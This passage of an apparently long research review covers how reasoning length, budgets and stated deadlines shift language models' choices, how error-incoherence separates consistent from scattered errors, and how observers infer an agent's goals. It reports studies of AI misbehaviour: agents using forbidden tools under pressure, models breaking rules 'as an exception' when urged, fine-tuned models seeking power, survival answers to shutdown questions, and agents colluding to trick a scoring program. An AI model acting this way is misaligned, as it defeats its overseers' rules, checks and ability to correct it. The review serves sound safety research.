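| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |

Only the Claude row compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The other rows compare models that also differ in their training, which could itself affect how they play. In the public goods game, switching on Claude's reasoning reduced cooperation by 6 percentage points, while the gap between Gemini's two models was 98 points. The dictator game is better evidence that reasoning itself matters, because Claude's giving fell by 9 points, about as much as the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

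The reasoning models' choices also don't all fit the goal of earning as many points as possible. In some games, players could give up points to punish someone who had been unfair. A player trying only to earn points would never do this in a single-round game, yet the DeepSeek and Claude models punished more with reasoning in some of these games and less in others. In a ten-round public goods game, all-o1 groups earned 740 points on average, while all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932. If o1's goal was to earn points, its reasoning was a poor way to achieve it, although o1 earned more than GPT-4o when the two played in the same group.

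Li and Shirado's title echoes a 2012 study by Rand and colleagues, who found that people who decided faster in such a game contributed more, and concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and become selfish on reflection. The finding has not held up well. In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues reported results from 21 laboratories that repeated one of the original experiments. People told to decide quickly contributed almost exactly as much as people told to wait, although about two thirds of the hurried group missed their time limit. Leaving out everyone who broke the timing rules made the hurried group look about 10 percentage points more generous, probably because people who manage to answer quickly differ from those who don't.

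### Requested and actual reasoning length

Language models also ignore time limits. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) requested several reasoning budgets through the same service and recorded the average number of reasoning tokens each model used.

| Tokens requested | Used by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Used by GPT-5.1 | Used by Qwen3 | Used by DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,074 | 1,188 |
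| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,321 | 1,555 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,440 | 1,605 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,436 | 1,617 |

Claude stayed within its reasoning limit but rarely came near the larger limits. GPT-5.1 did about the same amount of reasoning at every setting above zero, because the service converts the requested number into an effort level. A graph of its choices against the requested budget would therefore appear to cover an eightfold increase in reasoning that didn't happen. R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when the requested budget was zero, and 79% of R1's answers went over the 1,024-token limit.

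Plotting choices against the tokens a model actually used creates a different problem, because models reason longer on harder questions. Suppose a model uses 500 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% right, and uses 2,000 on hard ones and gets 50% right. Its longer answers will be less accurate even if length has no effect on accuracy. The same could happen with questions about values, if a model writes more when two of its aims conflict.

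Gema and colleagues partly avoided this problem in a second set-up, in which models chose their own reasoning length. They ranked five answers to each question from shortest to longest, so they compared only attempts at the same question. On the counting task with five distractions, R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. Requesting larger budgets from R1 produced no such fall. One explanation is that an attempt runs long because it has already gone wrong, as Wang's comparison of people and models also suggested. Another is that the requested budgets had little effect on how long R1 reasoned. Either way, the fall doesn't show that making R1 think for longer would make it less accurate.

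Kraishan used these token counts to test whether reasoning reduces biases familiar from human judgement. He wrote two versions of each of 30 short management decisions, differing only in a detail that shouldn't matter, such as an irrelevant number placed before an estimate. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, divided by the range of the answer scale. On an 11-point scale, an irrelevant number that moves the average answer from 4 to 6 gives a score of 0.2.

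Biases did not reliably shrink with longer reasoning in any of the four reasoning models, although they should have if hasty thinking caused them. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning, and if anything slightly more. Irrelevant numbers shifted every model's estimates towards them, by 0.16 on average. Asking the models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering slightly reduced this shift on all five questions with irrelevant numbers, but five questions are too few to rule out chance. The study provides little evidence about very long reasoning, because R1 and Qwen3 averaged at most about 3,400 tokens on any question, and Claude and GPT-5.1 far fewer.

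These results suggest that some errors persist even when a model reasons for longer, as shared errors do for Gabaix and Laibson's agent. An observer who expects a model's choices to converge on its real preferences given enough tokens could mistake such an error for a preference.

### A learned tendency that a little reasoning hides

Researchers can cut off a model's reasoning themselves instead of relying on requests. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. He made several copies and trained each further on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of answers that were subtly harmful rather than correct ranged from zero to 100% across the copies. He then asked each copy questions unrelated to medicine, such as whether it would accept more resources or autonomy than its task needed.

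The table shows the share of answers that clearly declined the extra resources or power, calculated from Kaplan's results. Each row uses a single set of weights, so only the reasoning changes from left to right.

| Training answers | No reasoning | Up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens | Up to 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 84.4% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| 75% harmful | 63.5% | 89.2% | 93.0% | 92.3% |
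| 100% harmful | 44.6% | 73.5% | 79.1% | 79.8% |

Without reasoning, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers appeared much more power-seeking than the copy trained on correct ones. A few sentences of reasoning removed most of the difference, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off before it was finished. On medical questions it hadn't seen, the copy trained on harmful answers gave harmful advice 42% of the time without reasoning and 2% of the time with it.

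Kaplan checked whether the model was planning to misbehave and then covering it up. Self-interested reasoning led to an acceptable answer in fewer than 2% of replies. In the copy trained only on harmful answers, the opposite was more common, with 22 of 335 replies going from acceptable reasoning to a self-interested answer.

He offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed the answers the model gives without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the model's earlier safety training take over. Finally, reasoning moves every copy towards 100%, which leaves less room for differences, though this can't account for a gap of more than 20 points.

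To separate the first two explanations, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either dots or one sentence repeated. In this run, with no reasoning, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers did 23 points worse than the copy trained on correct answers. The gap was 15 points with filler and 5 points with the model's own reasoning, so what the model writes matters. The filler may have helped too, but only one of four comparisons between filler and no reasoning showed a difference distinguishable from chance. Training the model on the same harmful answers with reasoning included would be a better test of the first explanation.

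Kaplan also measured the model's internal activity with reasoning off, along a direction that other researchers had linked to power-seeking. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the activity had moved 71% of the way towards that of the copy trained only on harmful answers. He takes this as a sign that the model's disposition had changed even when the answers it gave after reasoning looked normal. But training on correct advice moved the same measure about twice as far as the harmful content then did, and didn't make the model's behaviour worse. The measure is therefore evidence that the weights changed, but only weak evidence about the model's goals.

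### Deadlines stated in the prompt

A researcher can tell a model that it has one minute left without reducing the number of tokens it can write, or stop it after 256 tokens without telling it about the limit. In the notation used earlier, *a* = *P*(*s*, *R*, *b*), a stated deadline changes the situation *s*, and a real limit changes the budget *b*. People usually face both at once, since a chess player with five seconds left can see the clock and has less time to think.

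A stated deadline can change a model's behaviour even when it doesn't reduce the model's computation, for at least two reasons. The deadline may change what is sensible, as in Horvitz's intensive-care example. The model may also have learned how people behave in a hurry. Dziwniel and Lu's chess network blundered more when its clock ran low, although it did the same amount of computation. Language models learn from text in which people with deadlines cut corners, so they might also cut corners when given a deadline.

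The largest study of such pressure is *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 models as agents in simulated workplaces. Each agent had a task, a safe tool for doing it and a harmful tool that the instructions forbade. The safe tool always failed, with an error message saying that the agent wasn't to blame. The agent then received up to 12 messages, with the pressure and the seniority of the senders increasing over time. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end. The rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5% for o3 and from 3.7% to 77.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

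Some of this rise could come from agents having more chances to break the rule. An agent had up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 more after each one, and using the tool even once counted as a violation. If a model had a constant 5% chance of using the tool at each stage, its violation rate would be 5% before the pressure began and 49% over all 13 stages. The timing suggests that the messages also affected at least some models, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after one.

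In the study's "time" category, one of six kinds of pressure, the deadline isn't the only thing that changes. As it moves from over six months away to less than an hour, the messages also describe worse consequences, more urgency, closer monitoring and more resources, up to more than 20 times the normal amount. A separate score for time pressure would therefore not isolate the deadline's effect. The other kinds of pressure, such as financial trouble or the threat of replacement, also led models to use the forbidden tool, so the effect doesn't depend on deadlines.

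When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time on average, so they knew the rule. Yet many models' choices depended heavily on the tool's name. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the warnings about the tool's consequences remained. That increase is hard to explain if the model was weighing the harm.

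*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) comes closer to isolating urgency. In one example, an agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by 9:00 without using a plane, and finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late. When the prompt stresses urgency, the agent decides to book a flight "as an exception". When it doesn't, the agent refuses and explains that no permitted route is fast enough. Both versions have the same deadline and trains, so the difference comes from the emphasis, not the time available. But this is only one pair of examples, and a model's answers can vary between attempts.

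The main results cover travel planning, web browsing, other tool use and medical cases. GPT-4o followed 71.1% of the rules under low pressure and 54.5% under high pressure, while its task success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0%, presumably because breaking rules let it complete more tasks. But the high-pressure tasks combined urgency with obstacles and with goals that conflicted with the rules, so these figures don't isolate the effect of time pressure. In a separate test without urgent messages, agents also broke more rules when the tasks were made longer or the tools less reliable.

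Jiang and Tang argue that better reasoning worsens the drop in rule-following, because the model uses it to justify breaking the rule. Asking GPT-4o to check its plan for violations increased the drop only from 16.6 to 18.0 points, and they give no margin of error. They also found more elaborate justifications in more capable models, but comparing models doesn't test the effect of longer reasoning. When a separate step removed urgent language and error messages before the model planned, Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop shrank from 22.4 to 12.5 points, but GPT-4o's shrank only to 14.6. Because the step removed both at once, the result doesn't show which mattered.

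In a follow-up paper, *Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026), pressure depends on the work remaining divided by the resources left, multiplied by a factor for urgency:

$$\text{pressure} = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{work remaining}}{\text{resources left}} \times \text{urgency}\right),$$

where σ represents how sensitive the model is. A real limit would reduce the resources, and an urgent message would raise the last factor. The formula keeps the two apart, but the paper reports the same experiments and doesn't vary them separately. Doing so would take four groups of agents on the same tasks. One would hear about a deadline, one would have its reasoning cut short without being told, one would get both and one neither.

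### Revealing a goal, creating one or playing a part

When a model's choices change with longer reasoning, the extra reasoning may have helped it identify a goal it already had, produced a new goal, or led it to adopt a role that the prompt suggested. The studies above give some evidence about which explanation is correct.

If longer reasoning revealed a wish to survive in Claude Sonnet 4, that wish should also affect its answers to other questions where survival is relevant. For example, a model that wanted to keep running would have a reason to resist correction. But as its reasoning got longer, Sonnet 4's answers to the other sets of safety questions mostly stayed the same or varied without a clear trend. The survival questions also asked only for an opinion, so accepting or objecting to being unplugged had no consequences for the model.

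Role-playing fits Sonnet 4's answers better. In another experiment, Gema and colleagues showed that a familiar framing can mislead a model's reasoning. They wrote trivial questions in the style of famous puzzles, such as one that gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the puzzle and applied its complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant sentences that made the puzzle harder to recognise. An AI facing shutdown is a familiar scene from fiction, and a longer answer gives the model more room to continue it. Nobody has tested this explanation for the shutdown questions, but researchers could describe the same decision in dull administrative language and check whether long reasoning still changed the answers.

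GPT-4o's step-by-step play in the public goods game looks more like the pursuit of a goal that the reasoning created. Once the model had written a step about ensuring self-interest, it could treat that as the objective in the rest of its reasoning. Such a goal would last only as long as the text stayed in the model's context, because reasoning doesn't change the weights. It is hard to distinguish from a role the model adopts for one conversation, and there may be no difference between them. Removing the mention of self-interest from the steps, while keeping their number the same, would at least show whether length alone makes the model less cooperative.

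Kaplan's copies are the best evidence that reasoning can reveal something stable, because further reasoning eventually made little difference to their answers. The copy trained on 75% harmful answers lost nearly all its interest in power after a few sentences of reasoning, which suggests that training had mostly changed its *cached responses*, the answers it gives to a situation without working out the consequences. The copy trained only on harmful answers still gave self-interested answers about a fifth of the time, whether it had 1,024 or 4,096 tokens to reason. Those answers are better evidence of a changed goal, although they could also come from a habit that reasoning doesn't correct.

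## Consistent wrong goals versus scattered errors

The self-interested answers that persisted in Kaplan's experiment may have come from a goal that the model's safety training usually kept in check. Or the model may have had no stable goal, so its answers varied between attempts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference by checking whether models that fail tend to repeat the same mistake, as an agent pursuing the wrong goal would, or make a different one each time.

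The title comes from a blog post by co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He pointed out that many fears about superintelligent AI assume it would pursue one goal consistently, although intelligent people often don't. He had four people list 60 animals, AI models, institutions and well-known humans. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by how well a single consistent goal explained each entity's behaviour. The more intelligent entities tended to rank as less consistent. The rankings reflected only 11 people's opinions, so Hägele and colleagues set out to measure models' errors directly.

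### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The researchers gave a model the same question at least 30 times. *Bias* is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and *variance* is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. The two add up to the total error:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

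$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum \text{variance}}{\sum \text{error}}.$$

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. One model always answers B. Another picks B, C or D at random, so both are wrong every time. To compare them, write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and add up the squared differences. Any wrong answer then differs from the right one by 1² + 1² = 2. The second model's average answer is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which gives

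$$\text{bias}^2 = 1^2 + 3\times\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{3}, \qquad \text{variance} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + 2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers B, C or D at random | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The second model scores only 0.33 because it never picks A, which is itself a consistent mistake. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version of the score based on logarithms, which would give these models 0 and about 0.63. They found similar trends with both versions.

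An agent with the right goal can still make consistent errors. The hurried chess player takes the free pawn every time, so her mistake counts as bias even though she wants to win.

### Long attempts and large budgets

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models. The tasks included questions about graduate-level science, general knowledge, and AI safety, as well as 500 programming tasks in which a model had to fix a bug in real software. For each programming attempt, the researchers recorded which automated tests it passed.

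Hägele and colleagues first sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length, and on the programming tasks it rose with the number of actions. They call this their most robust finding. But models reason longer about harder questions, so the pattern could come from difficulty alone. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that sorting questions this way leaves that paper's conclusion open.

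Hägele and colleagues also noticed this problem, and compared attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts into those longer and shorter than its median for that question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more scattered. But when they assigned larger reasoning budgets on the science questions, accuracy rose and errors became slightly less scattered in every model except Sonnet 4.

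| Comparison | Held fixed | What varied | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with shorter or longer average reasoning | Model | Question, including its difficulty | Higher with longer reasoning |
| Shorter or longer attempts at one question | Model, question and budget | How each attempt happened to go | Much higher in longer attempts |
| Smaller or larger budgets | Model and set of questions | Budget the researchers assigned | Slightly lower with larger budgets, except in Sonnet 4 |

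These results are compatible if attempts tend to run long because they have already gone wrong, as Wang's results also suggested, and a larger budget gives the model more chance to recover. Sunde and colleagues found the same difference between time available and time spent in chess games.

Only the budget comparison tests the effect of giving a model a larger reasoning budget. It probably understates the effect of extra reasoning, since models often leave much of a larger budget unused, as Kraishan found.

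Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models notice and correct their mistakes. As a rough check, they counted how many times Qwen3 wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind. The check did not confirm their explanation. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on the science questions, and a higher count was associated with more scattered errors on the general-knowledge questions.

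Averaging several answers reduces scatter more reliably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model starts with a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.7, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.07 and error-incoherence from 0.70 to 0.19. The remaining error is mostly consistent, though it could come from a wrong goal or from the same faulty method each time. Averaging can't correct actions that an agent has already taken and can't undo, such as deleting a file.

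### Larger models and an imitation optimiser

On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less scattered than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, errors stayed equally scattered or became more scattered as model size increased, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but errors did not become more scattered with size in Llama 3.

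Failures on easy problems may be especially repetitive. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on the same mathematics problems with different numbers filled in. The failures clustered on a few of those numbers and recurred when a model tried again. Hägele and colleagues would count most of this error as bias, although the model presumably doesn't have the wrong answer as a goal.

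To study errors in a system with a known goal, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 example paths. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Every step began where the last one ended, so small errors could build up.

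Error-incoherence rose along the path, and bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. However, each network always chose its most likely next step, so the variance is between starting points, not between repeated attempts at the same problem.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, because they could follow the correct path only so far before they stalled. The objection is sound, since a network that stalls on the way to the right point can have a large bias without aiming for a different one. Its falling bias therefore needn't mean that its objective improved.

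### A ratio that rises as models improve

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, identify a more basic problem with comparing models of different sizes. When each answer is a single letter, the logarithmic version of error-incoherence is roughly

$$\frac{\text{attempts that differ from the model's most common answer}}{\text{attempts that are wrong}}.$$

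A model therefore scores 1, the maximum, if it answers every question correctly on eight of nine attempts, and 0.125 if it gives the same wrong answer on eight attempts and the right one on the ninth.

The ratio can also rise when a model becomes both more accurate and more consistent. Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times. The small model gives the same wrong answer every time on five questions and is right on eight of ten attempts at each of the others. The large model gives the same wrong answer every time on one question and is right on nine of ten attempts at each of the others.

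| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attempts out of 100 | 60 | 19 |
| Attempts that differ from its most common answer | 10 | 9 |
| Error-incoherence, approximately | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, the largest model in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families scored lower than the smallest on all four measures. The same was true on the science questions. Larger models therefore gave more consistent answers, even where a larger share of their remaining errors was scattered.

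RobertM had already complained that "incoherence" suggests muddled behaviour in general. One of the paper's authors replied that the name had caused confusion, suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency", and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it to clarify that the measure describes the make-up of errors, not how common they are or how consistent a model is when it succeeds. He defended the findings and said the link with task length was much firmer than any link with model size.

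Graham and colleagues' criticism is less of a problem for the findings about reasoning length. The ratio tends to fall when accuracy falls, yet it rose on questions with longer reasoning, where accuracy was lower. Among attempts at the same question, longer and shorter ones were about equally accurate, so a higher ratio should mean that the answers really were more scattered.

### Whether scattered errors rule out a wrong goal

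David Johnston, replying to RobertM, argued that scatter in an agent's errors is evidence about its goals. A capable agent with the wrong goal would usually know which action served that goal best and would keep choosing it, so its failures should be consistent. An agent that adopted a new goal at random each day would keep undoing its own work. Scattered failures in capable models would therefore be some evidence against the worry that models will become very good at pursuing goals nobody intended.

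This argument has exceptions. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to act unpredictably. A poker player who bluffs at random is still trying to win, but could score as highly incoherent if someone compared individual moves. RobertM raised the case of a model that hides a harmful goal during testing. Sohl-Dickstein replied that its failures would count as bias, because it would consistently cause the same unwanted outcome. That is true once the model acts on its goal, but while it behaves well, researchers may have only a few unrelated slips to measure, and those could look scattered.

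Researchers can calculate bias only when they know the right answer. Hägele and colleagues therefore relied on multiple-choice questions, software tests and a surface with a known lowest point. For safety questions without set answers, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only how widely those numbers varied. Variance generally rose with reasoning length on these questions too, but without a measure of bias, researchers can't tell what share of any failure was consistent.

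Answers can also vary for harmless reasons. Graham and colleagues point out that a model may read an ambiguous question in different ways, or may have to choose between options when it has no preference. In one earlier study, models had to say which country's citizens they would save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, so some of the variation in its forced choices may have come from indifference.

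The tasks also left out a likely source of consistent failure. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but expect it to dominate in capable models whose training rewards the wrong thing. A habit of answering too briefly, learned from a length penalty, would be part of the second gap. Agents can also share an unintended aim over a long task. METR, an outside evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many of about 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unsanctioned message board worked together over several days to trick the program scoring their tasks.

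### Models trained to have a bad goal

Researchers often study harmful goals by training a model to misbehave in one narrow area and counting its bad answers elsewhere. This count can't distinguish a model with a stable bad goal from one that switches between incompatible positions. Graham and colleagues therefore asked each model 175 short questions, 20 times each. They chose questions for which ambiguity or indifference could not easily explain contradictory answers. Another model then grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time.

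Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic expressed the equivalent of about 1.06 equally common positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws expressed about 2.4. That version also lost 16 percentage points on a mathematics test, so some of its contradictions could reflect lost ability. Other narrowly trained versions showed no such loss but still contradicted themselves more than ordinary models did. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data restored consistency in the only two versions tested this way, which had learned to give politically slanted answers about economics.

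The comparison may make the ordinary models look better than they are, because developers train them to answer many of the questions in a particular way. It still shows why a few alarming answers are weak evidence of a goal. Another version of GPT-4.1 was trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It often answered as Hitler when asked "Who are you?", and other researchers had taken this as a sign that it had adopted his persona. But Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?"

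## Inferring a goal and a budget together

Graham and colleagues' test can show that a model's answers don't fit any single goal. When an agent's behaviour does fit one, an observer still has to work out which goal it is, and the answer depends on how the observer thinks the agent plans. *Inverse planning* makes that assumption explicit. The observer lists the goals the agent might have, uses an assumed planner to calculate how likely each goal would make the observed action, and favours the goals that make it most likely. If *s* is the situation, *R* the goal and *a* the action, Bayes' rule gives

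$$\Pr(R \mid a, s) \propto \Pr(a \mid s, R)\,\Pr(R),$$

where Pr(*R*) is how plausible the goal seemed beforehand. Machine-learning researchers call a closely related family of methods inverse reinforcement learning. These methods infer a reward function from behaviour.

The planner that observers most often assume, apart from a perfect one, is the Boltzmann model:

$$\Pr(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_R(s,a')}}.$$

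*Q<sub>R</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* and then acts as well as possible. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very high, it almost always picks the best one. With β = 1 and two actions, the agent picks the better action 88% of the time if it is worth 2 more than the other, and 62% of the time if it is worth 0.5 more.

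### Why random noise is a poor substitute for limited search

The Boltzmann formula includes the value of each action but not how hard that value is to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with an agent in a maze that contains a blue star and an orange star. The agent goes to the orange star when the route there is easy to find, but goes to the blue star when finding that route takes a harder search, even though the best route to the orange star is not any longer.

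The Boltzmann model has to predict the same choice in both mazes. An observer who fits it to equal numbers of choices from each maze will see the agent choose each star half the time and conclude that it values them equally. Lowering β doesn't help, because the model would then predict unreliable choices in the easy maze too, where the agent always gets the star it prefers.

An observer can infer an agent's goal better by treating the agent's budget as a second unknown. Suppose a maze has a near exit and a far exit, and the observer initially thinks the agent is equally likely to want either. An observer who assumes the agent can search extensively expects it to take the near exit with probability 0.9 if it wants the near one and 0.1 if it wants the far one. After seeing the agent take the near exit, this observer is 90% sure that the agent wants that exit.

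A more careful observer allows an even chance that the agent has a short budget. With a short budget, an agent that wants the far exit will usually fail to find it, and will take the near one with probability 0.9. Its overall chance of taking the near exit is then ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.5, so the probability that the agent wants the near exit is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.5} \approx 0.64.$$

Now suppose someone moves the "far" exit close enough for the agent to find it on any budget, and the agent takes it. An agent that wanted the near exit would do this with probability 0.1, and one that wanted the far exit with probability 0.9. The probability that it wants the near exit falls to

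$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.17.$$

The same calculation also tells the careful observer about the budget.

| Explanation | Before any choice | After it takes the near exit | After it also takes the moved exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the near exit | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Wants the far exit, short budget | 25% | 32% | 75% |
| Wants the far exit, ample budget | 25% | 4% | 8% |

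After both choices, the observer who assumed the agent had ample search would be evenly split, because the first choice seemed such strong evidence for the near exit.

Watching the agent repeat its choice in the original maze would help much less than moving the exit. After two such choices, the observer who assumes ample search is 99% sure that the agent wants the near exit. The careful observer can never be more than 67% sure if the agent's budget stays the same, because an agent that wants the far exit but has a short budget behaves exactly like one that wants the near exit. To tell these two agents apart, the observer has to change how hard the far exit is to find or use other evidence, such as how long the agent takes to decide.

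### Learning the budget from behaviour

The careful observer simply assumed an even chance of a short budget. Jacob and colleagues developed a method, the *latent inference budget model*, that estimates the chance of each budget from the agent's actions. ("Latent" means that the observer can't see the budget directly.) It works as follows:

1. The observer chooses a planner that is an *anytime algorithm*, meaning one that can stop at any moment and still return an answer, usually a better one the longer it runs.
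2. Each agent, or group of similar agents, has its own probability of drawing each possible budget. Before every action, the agent draws one.
3. The agent runs the planner until the budget runs out, then chooses an action based on the results so far.
4. The observer calculates how likely the action would be under each budget, and averages these figures using the agent's probabilities for the budgets.
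5. The observer adjusts the goal and the budget probabilities together until they make all the observed actions as likely as possible.

For an agent *i* whose budget probabilities depend on parameters η<sub>i</sub>, step 4 is

$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \sum_b \Pr(b \mid \eta_i)\,\Pr(a \mid s, R, b).$$

An observer can try every budget with a single run of an anytime algorithm, because the run with the largest budget also produces the results for all the smaller ones. For budgets from 1 to 20 steps, the observer can run the planner once for 20 steps instead of running it 20 times for a total of 210 steps.

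The method usually assumes that all the agents in a population share a goal, so it attributes the differences between them to their budgets. This assumption makes sense for chess players who all want to win, but it would mislead an observer if the agents wanted different things.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on mazes, language and chess. For mazes and language, they compared it with a Boltzmann model. For chess, they compared it with a search program that always searches for the same amount of time but varies how much weight it gives its initial assessment of a move.

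| Task | What the budget limits | Correct with inferred budgets | Correct with comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting moves in simulated mazes | How many steps ahead the agent searches | 44% | 20% |
| Identifying the colour a person described, players grouped by skill | Rounds of reasoning about the listener | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| The same, rounds grouped by difficulty | Rounds of reasoning about the listener | 82.7% | 83.5% |
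| Predicting human chess moves, players grouped by rating | Amount of search before a move | 44.17% | 43.77% |

In the maze test, five simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead for exits with different rewards. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's β was about the same for all five agents. But the researchers had generated the agents' routes with the planner that their method assumes, so the test shows that the method works when the observer assumes the right planner. It doesn't show that real agents plan this way. The researchers think the remaining prediction errors came from wrongly inferred rewards, so an observer can estimate an agent's budget well and still be partly wrong about its goal.

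The language test used nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour and another picks it out from three. A speaker who thinks about the listener might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a better example of purple. Inferring budgets did not clearly improve accuracy, since even a model that took every description literally was right 83.3% of the time. The inferred budgets still differed with skill, indicating that the weakest players always spoke literally while stronger players sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them.

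In chess, the inferred budgets grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game, as we would expect if the method measured how much players think. However, the method improved move prediction by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. The test also provides little evidence about inferring goals, because the researchers fitted only the budgets, using a network they had already trained to evaluate positions.

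### Agents that plan a little, act and plan again

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that, like people, often sets off before it has planned the whole route. Each time it plans, the agent draws a random budget for how many possible situations it can examine, averaging about 40 at the settings the paper mostly uses. It tends to examine the most promising situations first, judging each by the steps needed to reach it plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. When the budget runs out, it heads for the last situation it examined. It plans again only when it reaches the end of its plan or something unexpected happens.

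The observer keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action and replaces those that have become very unlikely. It extends a guessed plan only when the agent reaches its end. A standard Boltzmann observer must instead work out the best action in every situation for every goal before it starts. In a puzzle about collecting gems, the new method took 0.86 seconds per action on average, compared with 154 seconds for a Boltzmann observer.

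In this puzzle, an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key opens only one door, so using a key too early can put a gem permanently out of reach. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten routes and judged which gem the agent wanted. The new method's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann observer. On one route, the agent turned back for a key it needed to reach the blue gem. People and the new method switched to blue, but the Boltzmann observer still favoured the yellow gem because it treated the retreat as noise.

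In addition to comparing each method with people's judgments, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how often it identified the true goal of simulated agents in four environments. A quarter of the way through the routes, the new method was ahead in three of them. By three quarters of the way, the Boltzmann observer was ahead in all four, with 80% against 74% in the gem puzzle. But the researchers had given the Boltzmann observer an unfair advantage by letting it use the full routes in advance to decide which situations to study. Without that help, it did no better than chance in the gem puzzle because it couldn't finish its calculations. Much of the new method's advantage therefore comes from needing less computation.

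### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended the model of short-sighted planning so that the agent can also carry out an action it didn't intend or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. Someone stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear", for example, might build "paer" before noticing the mistake.

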